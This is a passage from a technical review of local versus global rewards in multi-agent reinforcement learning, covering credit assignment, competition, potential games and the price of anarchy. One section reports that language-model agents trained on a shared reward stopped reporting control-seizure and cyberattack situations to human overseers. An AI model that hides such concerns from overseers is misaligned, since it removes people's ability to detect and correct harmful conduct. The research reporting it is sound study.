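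Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found that one of two language-model agents became lazy as the pair trained to solve mathematics problems. The agents take turns, with one planning and checking progress and the other carrying out the steps. Both run on the same weights with different instructions, and every turn receives the same credit for the final answer. As training went on, the second agent increasingly returned blank messages or repeated what the planner had said. Zhang and colleagues measured each agent's influence by hiding one message at a time from the model and recording how much its predictions for the next message changed. Both agents had contributed substantially before training, but afterward the second agent's influence was well below the planner's. The pair's score on the MATH500 test fell from 75.0 to 74.4, and instructions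 to avoid trivial replies raised it to 75.6.

The global reward may not be the main cause of laziness in agents. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the laziness to a term in the training formula that divides the credit for a conversation by its number of turns. If a two-turn conversation and a six-turn conversation both reach the right answer, each turn of the short one gets three times as much reinforcement. Conversations with a lazy agent tend to be short, so training favours them. Dividing by a smaller number also makes the penalty per turn larger when a short conversation fails, so the bias should favour short successes only. Zhang and colleagues say that the penalty is smaller, which seems to be a mistake. Removing the term reduced the laziness but did not eliminate it, so the global reward may also be a cause.

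### Drones with individual and shared rewards

*Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (Li and Li, 2026) compares global and local rewards as the number of drones grows. The simulated drones fly over a grid to carry out jobs such as inspecting wind turbines. Each job takes one to five time steps, several drones can work on the same job, and there are as many drones as jobs. A mission succeeds if the drones finish every job within 600 time steps and all have enough battery left to return to base. Each drone has its own neural network, which learns to predict the return of each possible action.

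On a grid of 5 × 5 points with two to ten drones, the success rates were similar under both rewards and approached 100% as jobs became denser. The individual reward led to faster missions, particularly with six or eight drones. Li and Li then enlarged the grid and the team together, keeping the density of jobs about the same:

| Grid | Drones | Individual reward | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|
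| 5 × 5 | 10 | Success close to 100% | Success close to 100% |
| 6 × 6 | 15 | Close to 100% | Success rate drops sharply as the grid and team grow, |
| 7 × 7 | 20 | Close to 100% | until training no longer converges and missions |
| 8 × 8 | 26 | Close to 100% | take almost the full 600 steps |

Li and Li attribute the result to credit assignment, and its direction fits the calculation at the start of this section, but its size is more surprising. By that calculation, 26 drones should need 25/9, or about 2.8, times as many trials as ten drones, so they should learn more slowly rather than fail. Training may have ended too soon. Li and Li describe a schedule that reduces random exploration from 50% of actions to 15% over about 117,000 time steps, apparently whatever the number of drones. If so, a team that needed three times as much experience would run out of time.

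The experiment can't separate the effect of adding drones from the effect of enlarging the map, which gives each drone further to fly and more situations to learn about. Li and Li also chose their training settings by testing the individual reward with four drones, so the shared reward might have done better with settings chosen for it.

Each drone's individual reward depends partly on the team's progress. The drones act one after another within each time step, and each receives credit for how much its own action reduced the total remaining work. It also gets a bonus for unused battery, but only once all the jobs are done. A drone earns as much for finishing another drone's job as for finishing its own, and it can't collect the bonus by leaving work undone. The study is therefore good evidence that feedback on an agent's own contribution helps large teams. It is weaker evidence for rewarding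 agents for their own results in general, because here those results were close to what the designer wanted.

### StarCraft and the case for simple methods

Despite these difficulties, experiments on a popular benchmark showed that a global reward can be useful even without a way of dividing the credit. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, each agent controls one unit in a small battle, and the whole team receives one reward. In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) trained the units with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy-gradient method that limits how far a single update can change the policy. Each agent learned from the team reward and its own observations, as if it were alone.

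This simple approach matched or beat QMIX, which learns a separate value for each agent and combines them into a team value, on several hard maps. On a map called corridor, it won 80% of battles, compared with 0% reported at the time for a version of PPO that used the full state in training. The limit on updates seems to have been essential. When Schroeder de Witt and colleagues removed both it and a similar limit on value estimates, performance was poor on all six maps tested. Lowering the learning rate did not have the same effect as the limits. They suggest that the limit on updates suppresses occasional disastrous updates while the other agents are also changing.

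The teams were small. Two of the hardest maps involve six and eight units, for which the formula 2(n − 1) gives only 10 and 14 trials of each action. The agents also shared one network, so every unit's experience in a battle helped train the same policy. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues conclude that these battles lack the coordination traps found in some simple games, perhaps because units can coordinate one step at a time instead of all at once.

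*Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) also found that replacing individual rewards with a team reward made little difference to several algorithms when agents could see the full state. But it used only one training run for each algorithm and type of reward, so it could have missed a substantial difference. *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization* (Kapoor, 2024) argues that multi-agent PPO assigns credit poorly as teams grow. Kapoor's version learns which teammates are relevant to an agent and ignores the rest when updating that agent. It learned from less data and reached higher final scores than ordinary multi-agent PPO on several tasks, including StarCraft. Kapoor reports gains even when agents received only a shared reward. The StarCraft results therefore show that plain PPO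 can be good enough for a small team, but they don't rule out gains from better credit assignment.

### Language-model teams

Zarov and colleagues cite the StarCraft results as a reason to try one total reward for their organisations of up to nine language-model agents. Sixteen organisations attempted each task separately. Training reinforced everything the agents wrote in attempts that scored above the average of the 16, and discouraged everything they wrote in attempts that scored below it. A serious mistake in an above-average attempt was therefore reinforced as much as another agent's correction of it.

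Such errors average out only over a lot of data. The batches began at 200 groups of 16, or 3,200 attempts per update, and grew to as many as 900 groups, or 14,400 attempts. Zarov and colleagues say the method needed these large batches, and it isn't clear to them whether it would work for hundreds of agents. They list three sources of noise: several agents share one reward, a single attempt can run to millions of tokens, and each batch covers many different kinds of task.

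The number of agents may matter least of the three. In the formula above, going from two agents to nine multiplies the number of trials by eight. But a language model working alone already learns from a single reward for thousands or millions of tokens, so the training method has to tolerate a lot of misplaced credit even with one agent. If the agents share one set of weights, training also needs to find only one policy, not nine.

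It is hard to tell how much the global reward contributed to the rise in the average score from 46.3% to 51.8%. Both averages include tests in which the model worked alone, and a fifth of the training attempts used a single agent. When Zarov and colleagues compared the finished model working alone and in organisations with up to eight hires, the organisations did better on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, by 3.6 points on average. On those 12, a single agent that had to write as much text achieved about four fifths of the gain but took about three times as long. Zarov and colleagues did not have the computing power to train a single agent on the same tasks for comparison. They also report no run in which agents learned from their own rewards, so we can't tell from the study whether a global reward works better than a local one.

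The agents do not seem to have become lazy in any simple sense. The share of organisations in which a specialist planned or offered to help a colleague rose from 10% to about 60% during training. However, eight specialists wrote only about 2.3 times as much code as one. This is at most weak evidence of free riding, because some specialists were testing or reviewing instead of writing, and many tasks had a fixed amount of code to write.

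Training on a shared reward did not make the model more cooperative in general. Zarov and colleagues tested it in a stag hunt, a game in which eight players can each take a small guaranteed payment or try for a larger one that requires at least six of them to take part. The share of agents that tried for the larger payment fell from 98% early in training to 56% at the end. The agents reasoned mostly about whether they could rely on the others. Each agent has its own payoff in this game, whereas in training they shared one reward, so an agent that trusted a colleague could not lose more than the colleague did.

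The more worrying change was in how often agents reported problems to humans. Zarov and colleagues put groups of agents into three simulated situations at ten points during training, with 30 runs each time:

| Situation | Early in training (step 50) | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Agents could take control from a human committee | Every run reported a concern to an inspector | At most 7% of runs from step 100 |
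| Other agents pressed them to join a cyberattack | 77% of runs reported it | 0–3% from step 150, and none from step 186 |
| Engineers had to sign a falsified safety report | 68% of engineers told the regulator | About 37% at steps 165–170, 68% at step 190, 53% at step 200 |

Almost all agents still refused the harmful action, but in the first two situations they stopped telling anyone outside the group. Zarov and colleagues suggest this happened because training never rewarded outside reporting, but say their experiments do not isolate the cause. If they are right, the problem comes from the reward omitting reporting rather than from all agents sharing the reward. A local reward for finishing one's own tasks would also omit reporting, and other researchers have seen single agents report less when the task gave them more alternatives to reporting.

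In *Kimi K2.5*, the Kimi Team made the opposite choice and trained only the main agent, or orchestrator. The helpers are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model, and the orchestrator treats their answers like search results. The team wanted to avoid unstable training and unclear credit, since whether the final answer is correct doesn't show how well each helper did. To save computing power, the team began with small helper models and later switched to larger ones.

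When only the orchestrator learns, credit doesn't have to be divided among the agents, although the helpers' answers still vary at random and add noise to the result. On broad search tasks, the system scored 79.0% on F1, a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and ran up to 4.5 times faster. The approach also works with larger teams. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Kimi K2.5 can use up to 100 helpers and its successor K2.6 up to 300. However, the helpers don't learn from the work, so they can't develop the habits that Zarov and colleagues saw emerge, such as reviewing one another's code, unless the orchestrator asks for them. Training every agent on a global reward now looks feasible with very large batches and fewer than ten agents, but training only the orchestrator is the safer choice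 with a hundred agents and no individual feedback.

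## Why agents with local rewards come to compete

Bagnell and Ng's learner used local rewards as data but still aimed to maximise the global reward. Agents can come to compete when each one instead maximises its own local reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) gives the usual view, that a local reward "often promotes competitive rather than collaborative behavior". How often this happens depends on how each agent's actions affect the others' rewards.

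### Effects that a local reward leaves out

Suppose the system objective is the sum of the local rewards, G = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ. When agent i changes its action and the others keep theirs, G changes by

ΔG = Δrᵢ + (the total change in the other agents' rewards).

A local reward gives the agent only Δrᵢ. Training therefore reinforces an action that raises the agent's reward by 1 and lowers the others' by 5 just as strongly as one that raises its reward by 1 and leaves the others' unchanged. Economists call this omitted effect on others an externality. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the idea to learning agents and gives pollution, overfishing and traffic as classic examples. The harm lowers the other agents' rewards but not the reward of the agent that caused it. The other agents experience it only as a worse environment and adapt as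 best they can.

In the example with ten robots and two loading bays, a robot in bay B gains by moving to bay A whenever 12 − (k + 1) is more than the 2.5 it earns in B, which holds when k is 8 or less. Robots therefore keep moving until nine are in A, earning 3 each. The tenth would earn only 2 there, so it stays in B. If no robot randomizes its choice, every equilibrium has this nine-to-one split, though any of the ten can be the one in B. G is then 29.5, which is 38% below the optimum of 47.5.

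The table follows the moves that take the robots from the optimum to the equilibrium.

| Robots in A | Robot that moves | Robots already in A | Change in G | G afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 → 6 | 2.5 → 6 (gains 3.5) | Five lose 1 each | −1.5 | 46 |
| 6 → 7 | 2.5 → 5 (gains 2.5) | Six lose 1 each | −3.5 | 42.5 |
| 7 → 8 | 2.5 → 4 (gains 1.5) | Seven lose 1 each | −5.5 | 37 |
| 8 → 9 | 2.5 → 3 (gains 0.5) | Eight lose 1 each | −7.5 | 29.5 |

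Each successive move gains the moving robot less and does more damage. The first robot to move went from 2.5 to 6, but three later arrivals brought it down to 3. Compared with the optimum, four robots end up 0.5 better off each, five end up 4 worse off each, and the robot still in B receives the same reward as before. No robot was told to compete, but each move was the right response to the robot's own reward.

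Up to k = 5, a robot that increases its own reward by entering A also increases G. The fifth robot gains 4.5 and lowers the others' total reward by 4, so G still rises. But learning continues past this point, and more robots learn to enter A. Ten untrained robots that pick a bay at random have an expected G of 45, so training with local rewards makes this team perform considerably worse than no training.

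*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) reports the same result with deep reinforcement learning. Simulated agents collect apples, which regrow faster when more uncollected apples are nearby and stop regrowing where agents have picked them all. A single agent learned to harvest sustainably. When several agents each learned from their own harvest, apples stayed plentiful for about 900 episodes while the agents were still unskilled. Then the agents became good at harvesting and stripped the map. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they moved at random. One agent holding back would not have saved the apples, because the others would have taken them.

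### Crowding, obstruction, withholding and miscoordination

Crowding happens when agents use a shared resource so heavily that it serves all of them badly. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example in which five agents request computing power from a pool of 20 units. When the total requested exceeds 20, each agent's useful share is its request multiplied by (20/total)². If each requests 4 units, each gets 4. If one then requests 8, it gets 8 × (20/24)² = 5.6, and the others drop to 2.8 each. If all five request 8, each gets 8 × (20/40)² = 2, so half the pool is wasted.

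Agents can also compete more directly, by taking what another agent would have used or stopping it from using it. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes this kind of monopoly from crowding, in which nobody ends up with most of the resource. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. In the apple game, agents could fire a beam that removed another agent for 25 steps. Firing earned no reward and took time, so the agents soon stopped. Once apples became scarce, they learned to fire it at rivals.

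Withholding means failing to give help or information that others need. Suppose two agents each hold a fact that would raise the other's reward by 3, and sending it lowers the sender's own reward by 1. The table gives the row agent's reward, then the column agent's.

| | Sends | Stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Sends** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Stays silent** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

With local rewards, an agent earns 1 more by staying silent than by sending a message, whatever the other agent does, so both stay silent and get nothing. If the global reward is the sum of their local rewards, each message adds 2 to it, so both agents send.

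Even a very small penalty for helping teammates can be enough to stop agents from helping, because a local reward gives them nothing for it. In the task where language-model agents had to combine their private numbers, Jha and colleagues also trained agents that were each rewarded only for getting their own list right. The only penalty for sending a message was a small deduction for the text it used. More and more agents learned to read their teammates' numbers before sending their own, and many eventually never sent anything. All the agents were copies of one model, so sharing weights did not prevent the problem.

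If sending information doesn't affect an agent's local reward, that reward gives it no reason to either send or withhold. The outcome then depends on how the agents already tend to behave, which may not help the group. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) put eight language models in a setting where they could help each other at no loss to themselves, and told them to maximise the group's revenue. Some still withheld information that others had asked for. So when language models withhold information, their rewards don't necessarily conflict.

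Miscoordination needs no conflict at all. Two robots that meet in a narrow aisle can both keep left or both keep right, and they get stuck if they choose differently:

| | Keeps left | Keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both agents already get the same reward in every cell of the payoff table, so switching to a global reward changes nothing. In an experiment in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, two language models had to clear a path for emergency vehicles. One had been trained on the American rule of pulling over to the right, and the other on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. They failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

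The robots at the loading bays can also miscoordinate under a global reward. The reward is highest when five of them are in A, but it doesn't matter which five. If they can't agree and each tosses a coin, they lose 2.5 on average, compared with 18 at the equilibrium under local rewards.

Crowding, taking and obstructing count as competition because one agent gains at the expense of others, even if its policy ignores them. Withholding information counts only when the other agent's success would hurt the silent agent, as in a ranking. An agent that stays silent to avoid a small penalty is closer to a free rider. Miscoordination is not competition, and a designer who confuses the two will change the rewards when the agents need a convention or a way to communicate.

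### Harmless local rewards and built-in conflicts

Local rewards are harmless when agents never affect one another, like taxis in different cities. They are also harmless when every change that raises an agent's own reward also raises the global reward G, and every change that lowers its own reward also lowers G. Both parts of this second condition are necessary. For example, if clearing a blocked aisle would lower a robot's own reward by 1 but raise the others' rewards by 5, the robot will leave the aisle blocked, even though it harms nobody by acting in its own interest.

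Whether a reward meets this condition can depend on the size of the team. With five robots, the loading-bay reward is harmless, because all five go to A, which is also the best result. A designer who tested the reward on a team this small would find no problem. With six robots, all six go to A and the team loses 4% of the optimum. The loss rises to 25% with eight robots and 38% with ten.

Agents with local rewards can also avoid competing when their actions help one another enough. In a second task from Jha and colleagues, agents searched a maze of rooms for an exit that any of them could find alone. Teammates' reports helped each agent earn its own reward, and individual rewards did not cause communication to break down.

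Some scoring rules, by contrast, guarantee conflict. If a fixed prize goes to the robot that ships the most orders, the robots' rewards always add up to the same amount, so one can gain only if another loses. The same is true of rankings and zero-sum scores. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that two agents that pursue the same prize do not share an objective if only one can win it.

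Such rules also reward sabotage as much as good work. Suppose a robot is on track to ship 10 orders and its rival 11. The robot could work faster and ship 12, for a total of 23. Or it could block the rival's aisle, which would cut its own orders to 9 and the rival's to 8, for a total of 17. Either way, it ships more than its rival and wins the prize. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) reports that local rewards worked well in the ordinary version of a food-gathering benchmark but failed in two of three scenarios that combined winner-take-all scoring with a need to cooperate.

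### Potential games

It may seem odd that ten robots, each chasing its own reward and changing the others' rewards as it does so, settle anywhere at all. They do so because the bays form a potential game. In such a game there is one function Φ of the joint action, the potential, with a special property: whenever a single agent changes its action, Φ changes by exactly as much as that agent's reward. For the bays it is

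Φ(k) = 11 + 10 + … + (12 − k) + 2.5(10 − k).

A robot that moves into A, raising the number there from k to k + 1, changes Φ by 12 − (k + 1) − 2.5, which is also the change in its own reward. Φ therefore rises whenever a robot moves to increase its own reward. There are only 1,024 joint actions, so Φ can't rise forever, and the robots must eventually reach an equilibrium, where none of them can gain by moving. Garrido-Merchán credits Rosenthal with the construction, which dates from 1973 and works for every congestion game.

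The argument does not involve G. From k = 5 to k = 9, Φ rises from 57.5 to 61, 63.5, 65 and 65.5, while G falls from 47.5 to 29.5. The two differ because Φ is the sum of what each robot in A would have earned on arrival, whereas G is the sum of what they all earn now, after later arrivals have slowed them down. Under a global reward the potential is G, so the agents increase the function the designer cares about, although they can still get stuck at a local maximum lower than the best one.

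The argument assumes that robots move one at a time. Suppose all ten start in B, each sees that it could earn 11 in A, and they move together. Each then earns only 2, so they all return to B for 2.5 each, and the cycle repeats. G averages 22.5 over this cycle, even less than at the equilibrium. Small policy changes avoid this problem. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (2021) extends the idea to games with many states and studies agents that each follow the gradient of their own return. According to Garrido-Merchán, such agents reach an equilibrium in these games.

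A shared reward plus a term that depends only on the agent's own action is a common example of this structure. The earlier example of agents with an energy penalty has this form, so learning settles in that case too, though it may settle on every agent being idle.

Zero-sum scoring usually has no potential function, so learning may never settle. Garrido-Merchán ran two learners against each other at rock-paper-scissors, starting near the equilibrium, where each move is equally likely. After 2,000 steps their policies were much further from the equilibrium than at the start, although their average play over time approaches it.

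### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy measures how much a group loses when its agents pursue their own rewards. It is the best achievable total divided by the total at the worst equilibrium, so 1 means no loss. For the loading bays it is 47.5/29.5 = 1.61. Some papers invert the fraction, including *Convergence and Price of Anarchy Guarantees of the Softmax Policy Gradient* (2022), which would make it 0.62.

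These figures assume that each robot makes a definite choice. In another equilibrium, every robot picks A with probability 17/18 and expects 2.5 in either bay, for a total of 25 and a price of anarchy of 1.9. No equilibrium can be worse, because any robot can secure 2.5 by going to B. Learners are unlikely to stay at this equilibrium, because as soon as one robot becomes more likely to pick B, all the others do better in A.

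A related measure, the price of stability, uses the best equilibrium instead of the worst. In the bays this is also 1.61, so helping the robots choose among equilibria would not reduce the loss. The designer has to change the rewards or make the decision for them. Under a global reward the price of stability is always 1, because the best joint policy is an equilibrium, so any loss at an equilibrium is due to miscoordination. Comparing the two measures is a good way to tell whether a team needs new rewards or better coordination.

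Garrido-Merchán advises practitioners to compute the price of anarchy before attributing poor results to the training algorithm. If the robots earn 29.5, they have learned exactly the behavior their rewards encourage, and a better algorithm would only help them learn it faster. Robots earning only 22 have a learning problem in addition to the one with their rewards.

The price of anarchy can rarely be computed exactly in a large system, because that requires finding both the optimum and the worst equilibrium. *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2020) points this out and instead has agents estimate an upper bound from their own learning progress. Theory also gives bounds for whole classes of games. When many small drivers choose their own routes, and each road's delay is constant or grows linearly with its traffic, the average delay is at most 4/3 of the optimum. Two roads are enough to reach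 this limit, if one has a fixed delay of 1 and the other has a delay equal to the share of drivers on it. Everyone takes the second road and waits 1, but an even split would cut the average to 0.75.

The 4/3 limit doesn't cover the loading bays, which have a few robots earning rewards rather than many drivers facing delays. More general bounds rely on smoothness, a condition that limits how much one agent can affect the others. Garrido-Merchán notes that in single-step games these bounds hold even for learners that never converge, as long as each does as well in the long run as its best fixed action. *Convergence and Price of Anarchy Guarantees of the Softmax Policy Gradient* extends smoothness to Markov games.

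Giving selfish agents more options can make them all worse off. Garrido-Merchán's example is Braess's paradox. Drivers choose between two routes, each with one road whose delay equals its share of the traffic and one with a fixed delay of 1. They split evenly, and each trip takes 1.5. If a shortcut with no delay then connects the two roads whose delay depends on traffic, every driver uses both, and each trip takes 2. So a robot team that does worse after its designer adds new actions may still have learned well.

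### When competition helps

Competition is useful when the designer wants something other than a high total reward across the agents. In self-play, a program learns a game such as chess by playing copies of itself. The two players' rewards sum to zero, but the designer wants a skilled policy, and each copy faces an opponent that improves at the same rate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists markets and adversarial training among the settings where people want AI systems to compete, and warns that some methods of supervising AI would fail if the systems cooperated.

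Competition can also help a team search for better strategies. *Constructive Conflict-Driven Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Diversity* (2025) placed four agents near four rooms, one of which held more food than a single agent could collect in the time allowed. Agents trained with another method spread out, one to a room. The new method ranked the agents by a bonus it added during training, and two of them learned to share the rich room, which was the best joint strategy. The agents competed for the bonus, but the objective was still the amount of food the team collected.

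Even obstruction can raise G if it relieves crowding. In the apple game, the total harvest recovered once agents began to remove one another, and it ended slightly above its original level because fewer agents were harvesting at any moment and the apples had time to regrow. Similarly, a robot that kept four others out of bay A would restore the optimum. But a designer who controls the team can get the same benefit by sending fewer agents, without training them to attack one another.

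The argument that prizes raise effort applies less well to learning agents than to people. A prize gives people a reason to work harder when effort is unpleasant and hard to observe, but a learning agent has no dislike of effort unless its reward penalizes it. A ranking can still be informative. If all robots ship more on busy days, comparing them removes the effect of demand and shows which ones chose better actions. This is reasonably safe when the agents work in separate copies of the environment and cannot affect one another's results. In a shared warehouse, the same ranking would also reward a robot for blocking other robots in the aisle.

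## Experiments comparing local and global rewards

A researcher can measure a reward's effect on a team by changing only the reward and keeping the task, the learning algorithm and the amount of training fixed. The researcher then has to compare teams on the system objective, because the rewards are on different scales. In the maze experiment described below, agents with a global reward averaged 0.79 per attempt late in training and agents with an individual reward averaged 0.20, but both kinds of team solved 89% of their mazes. The individual average was lower only because at most one of the four agents could earn the reward.

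### Pooling private numbers

Jha and colleagues trained teams of four language-model agents on two tasks, with either a global reward or an individual one. In the number task described earlier, where agents have to pool their private numbers, every agent received the global reward when any of the four submitted a correct list. An agent received the individual reward only for submitting a correct list itself. The problems, the messaging tools and the limits on text were the same in both conditions.

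The agents were copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model with 0.6 billion parameters. After 200 training updates, each model tried 32 new problems six times, with a different random seed each time. Success rates rose from below 2% to 93% for teams trained on the global reward and to 13% for teams trained on the individual reward. Jha and colleagues also trained a model to imitate its own successful teams, but it reached only 35%, so imitating successful examples was not enough to match training on the global reward.

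The way training hands out credit probably explains much of the gap. Eight teams attempt each problem, and training reinforces whatever scored above the average for that problem. Suppose one team of the eight succeeds, because all four agents sent their numbers and one of them put the list together correctly. Leaving out the small deduction for text, the weights on what each agent wrote are roughly these:

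| | Global reward | Individual reward |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that submitted the correct list | +2.6 | +5.6 |
| Its three teammates, who sent their numbers | +2.6 | −0.2 |
| Agents in the seven teams that failed | −0.4 | −0.2 |

Training with the global reward increases the probability of the messages that made the list possible, whereas the individual reward slightly reduces it, just as it reduces the probability of everything the failed teams did.

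Over the last 50 updates with individual rewards, an agent that never sent its number was right 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for agents that sent theirs. Its team was about 6 percentage points less likely to succeed. This can happen even if staying silent doesn't make an agent any better at the task. If one of the four agents withholds its number, the other three can only guess it, so only the silent agent can know the whole list.

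With individual rewards, the share of agents that read their messages before sending their own number therefore rose from about 20% to 48%. With the global reward, it fell to 0.4%, and about 80% of teams settled on one broadcast from each agent. A few individually rewarded teams had every agent broadcast its number and did far better than teams that exchanged direct messages about the same problem, but this cooperative pattern didn't spread.

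The individually rewarded agents clearly withheld their numbers, but not out of calculation. Jha and colleagues used the same instructions in both conditions, so even these agents had read that the whole team shared one reward. Late in training, the silent agents planned to send their number in 47% of their turns and mentioned rewards or credit in only 1% of their written reasoning, so a developer checking that reasoning for signs of selfishness would have found almost none. Many seem to have been distracted. When a teammate's message interrupted an agent's first turn, the agent never sent its own number in 54% of cases, compared with 16% otherwise. Agents had this habit before much training. It grew under the individual reward but disappeared under the global reward, because agents learned to send their numbers before any message could arrive.

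The models also worked in larger teams without further training:

| Team size | Lead of the global reward over the individual one |
|---|---|
| 4 (as in training) | 81 percentage points |
| 6 | 85 |
| 8 | 55 |
| 12 | 18 |

With 16 agents, every method struggled. The globally rewarded teams' lead shrank because they got worse at collecting so many numbers, while the other teams already succeeded so rarely that their results could not fall much further.

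Jha and colleagues trained each condition only once. The six seeds show how much the results varied by chance during testing, but not how much they would vary between training runs. An 80-point effect is unlikely to disappear with retraining, especially since its mechanism is so clear, but the exact figures could easily change.

### Searching a maze

The second task used a larger model, Qwen3-1.7B. Each agent explores its own copy of a maze with 391 rooms, 27 of which are dead ends, and one of the dead ends is the exit. A thorough search can take 780 moves, more than an agent can usually make within its text limit, so a team does better by dividing the maze among its agents. The attempt ends when any agent reaches the exit.

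| Training | Success with four agents |
|---|---|
| Global reward, with messages | 90% |
| Individual reward, with messages | 91% |
| Global reward, no messages | 70% |
| Agents trained alone, four independent attempts | 80% |

The choice of reward made no significant difference. The spread across the six seeds gives a 95% interval from about 5 points in favour of the individual reward to 3 points in favour of the global one. This interval accounts for random variation in testing but not in training. Being able to send messages mattered far more than the choice of reward.

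Reading teammates' reports helps an agent earn its own reward, but the reason to send them is less obvious. Under the individual reward, only the first agent to reach the exit earns anything. Announcing which branch it is taking may help an agent by keeping others out of that branch, but reporting a dead end mostly saves its rivals time.

The agents may have kept sending such reports because they had already learned to. Before reinforcement learning, Jha and colleagues trained them to imitate scripted explorers that announced their branches and reported dead ends. This training alone enabled the teams to solve 85% of the test mazes, and reinforcement learning added only 5 or 6 percentage points. The experiment therefore shows that an individual reward didn't destroy existing cooperation within 200 updates, but not that it would have produced that cooperation. Without demonstrations, even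 a team trained with the global reward solved only 14% of the mazes, and there was no individually rewarded team to compare it with.

Teams without messages coordinated poorly. Every agent saw the doors of a room in the same order, and agents with similar habits took the same first door. When the exit was behind the third door, these teams succeeded only about half the time, even at the end of training. They shared one reward, so no agent gained from following the others. The 70% figure probably overstates the problem, because these agents had learned from demonstrations that used messages and then lost the ability to send them.

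Agents also misled one another by accident. In 32% of failed attempts by globally rewarded teams that could send messages, an agent had read a false report that the exit's branch was empty. The senders had usually not finished searching. No agent could benefit from a false report under a global reward, so false reports alone are poor evidence of competition.

### Pong with a changing prize

In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues shifted two agents between competition and cooperation by changing one number in the reward. The agents played Pong, a video game in which each player moves a paddle to hit a ball back. Each agent learned separately with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimated the return of each action from the screen images.

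Tampuu and colleagues always deducted 1 point from an agent that missed the ball, and varied the other agent's reward for that miss from +1 to −1. At +1 the game is zero-sum. At −1 both agents lose a point whenever either misses, so the reward is global. At 0 each agent is penalised only for its own misses, so the reward is local. Values between 0 and −1 mix the two, so at −0.5 the reward is half local and half global.

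| Reward when the other agent misses | Type of reward | Hits per point | Wall bounces per hit | Frames before serving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | Zero-sum | 7.2 | 0.87 | 114 |
| +0.5 | Competitive, with a smaller prize | 6.9 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0 | Local | 4.3 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.5 | Half global | 6.2 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | Three-quarters global | 410 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | Global | 655 | 0.01 | 393 |

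The local reward produced the shortest rallies, with even fewer hits than the zero-sum game. It doesn't reward an agent for beating the other player, but the agents' interests still conflict. When one agent misses, the point ends and the other can't be penalized until the next serve, so an agent can protect itself by hitting shots that are hard to return. The wall bounces fit this explanation. A ball that comes off the walls is harder to follow, and such shots became rare only as the penalty for the other agent's misses grew. This looks like obstruction, although Tampuu and colleagues don't use the term. It's less clear why zero-sum agents had longer rallies than locally rewarded ones, but they served sooner, so they may have had more practice.

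The change was also abrupt. Moving from a purely local reward to one that was half global added about two hits per point, and the next step added about 400. In some of these games the agents found a way to keep the ball in play indefinitely by passing it straight across the top of the screen, so the averages are very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 543 hits around the mean of 655. Tampuu and colleagues seem to have trained only one pair of agents for each reward and tested each pair in ten games.

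The global reward only penalised lost balls, so agents had no reason to start a new point. They took about 400 frames to serve, which is how long it takes when they press the serve button only by chance. The two agents shared the same goal and were following their reward, but a designer who wanted to see them play would have needed to reward hits as well.

### Apples, wolves and more capable learners

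In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) gave each agent its own reward and varied the environment and the learners. They did not train any team on a global reward, so their study shows when individual rewards lead to conflict but not how much a global reward would have helped.

In the Gathering game, two agents collect apples for 1 point each, and each apple grows back after a delay. An agent can also fire a beam, which earns no points, and two hits remove the other agent for a while. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often if apples grew back slowly or if hits removed the rival for a long time. They rarely fired at each other when apples were plentiful. The same kind of obstruction appeared in the apple-harvesting study described earlier, which used a similar beam.

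Leibo and colleagues then checked whether these games were social dilemmas. They took peaceful policies from the rich environments and aggressive ones from the poor environments, paired them in every combination, and recorded each agent's average reward in a payoff table like that of a one-step game. Where the payoffs formed a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma. An agent gained by removing a peaceful rival and keeping all the apples. It also had reason to fear being peaceful, because a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never got time alone with the apples, while two aggressive agents took turns removing each other and each got some.

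In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one touches it, every wolf within a set radius earns a reward, which is larger if both are inside. The wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint capture was larger and when the radius was larger. The effect of the radius may be partly automatic, since a larger one also includes wolves that merely happen to be nearby. Some pairs learned to meet before hunting, while in others the first wolf to find the prey waited for its partner.

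The failure in Wolfpack is lone hunting. Under some settings, the payoffs formed a stag hunt, in which both wolves do best by hunting together but hunting alone is safer, so lone hunting is miscoordination. Under others, the payoffs formed a prisoner's dilemma, and lone hunting is closer to withholding.

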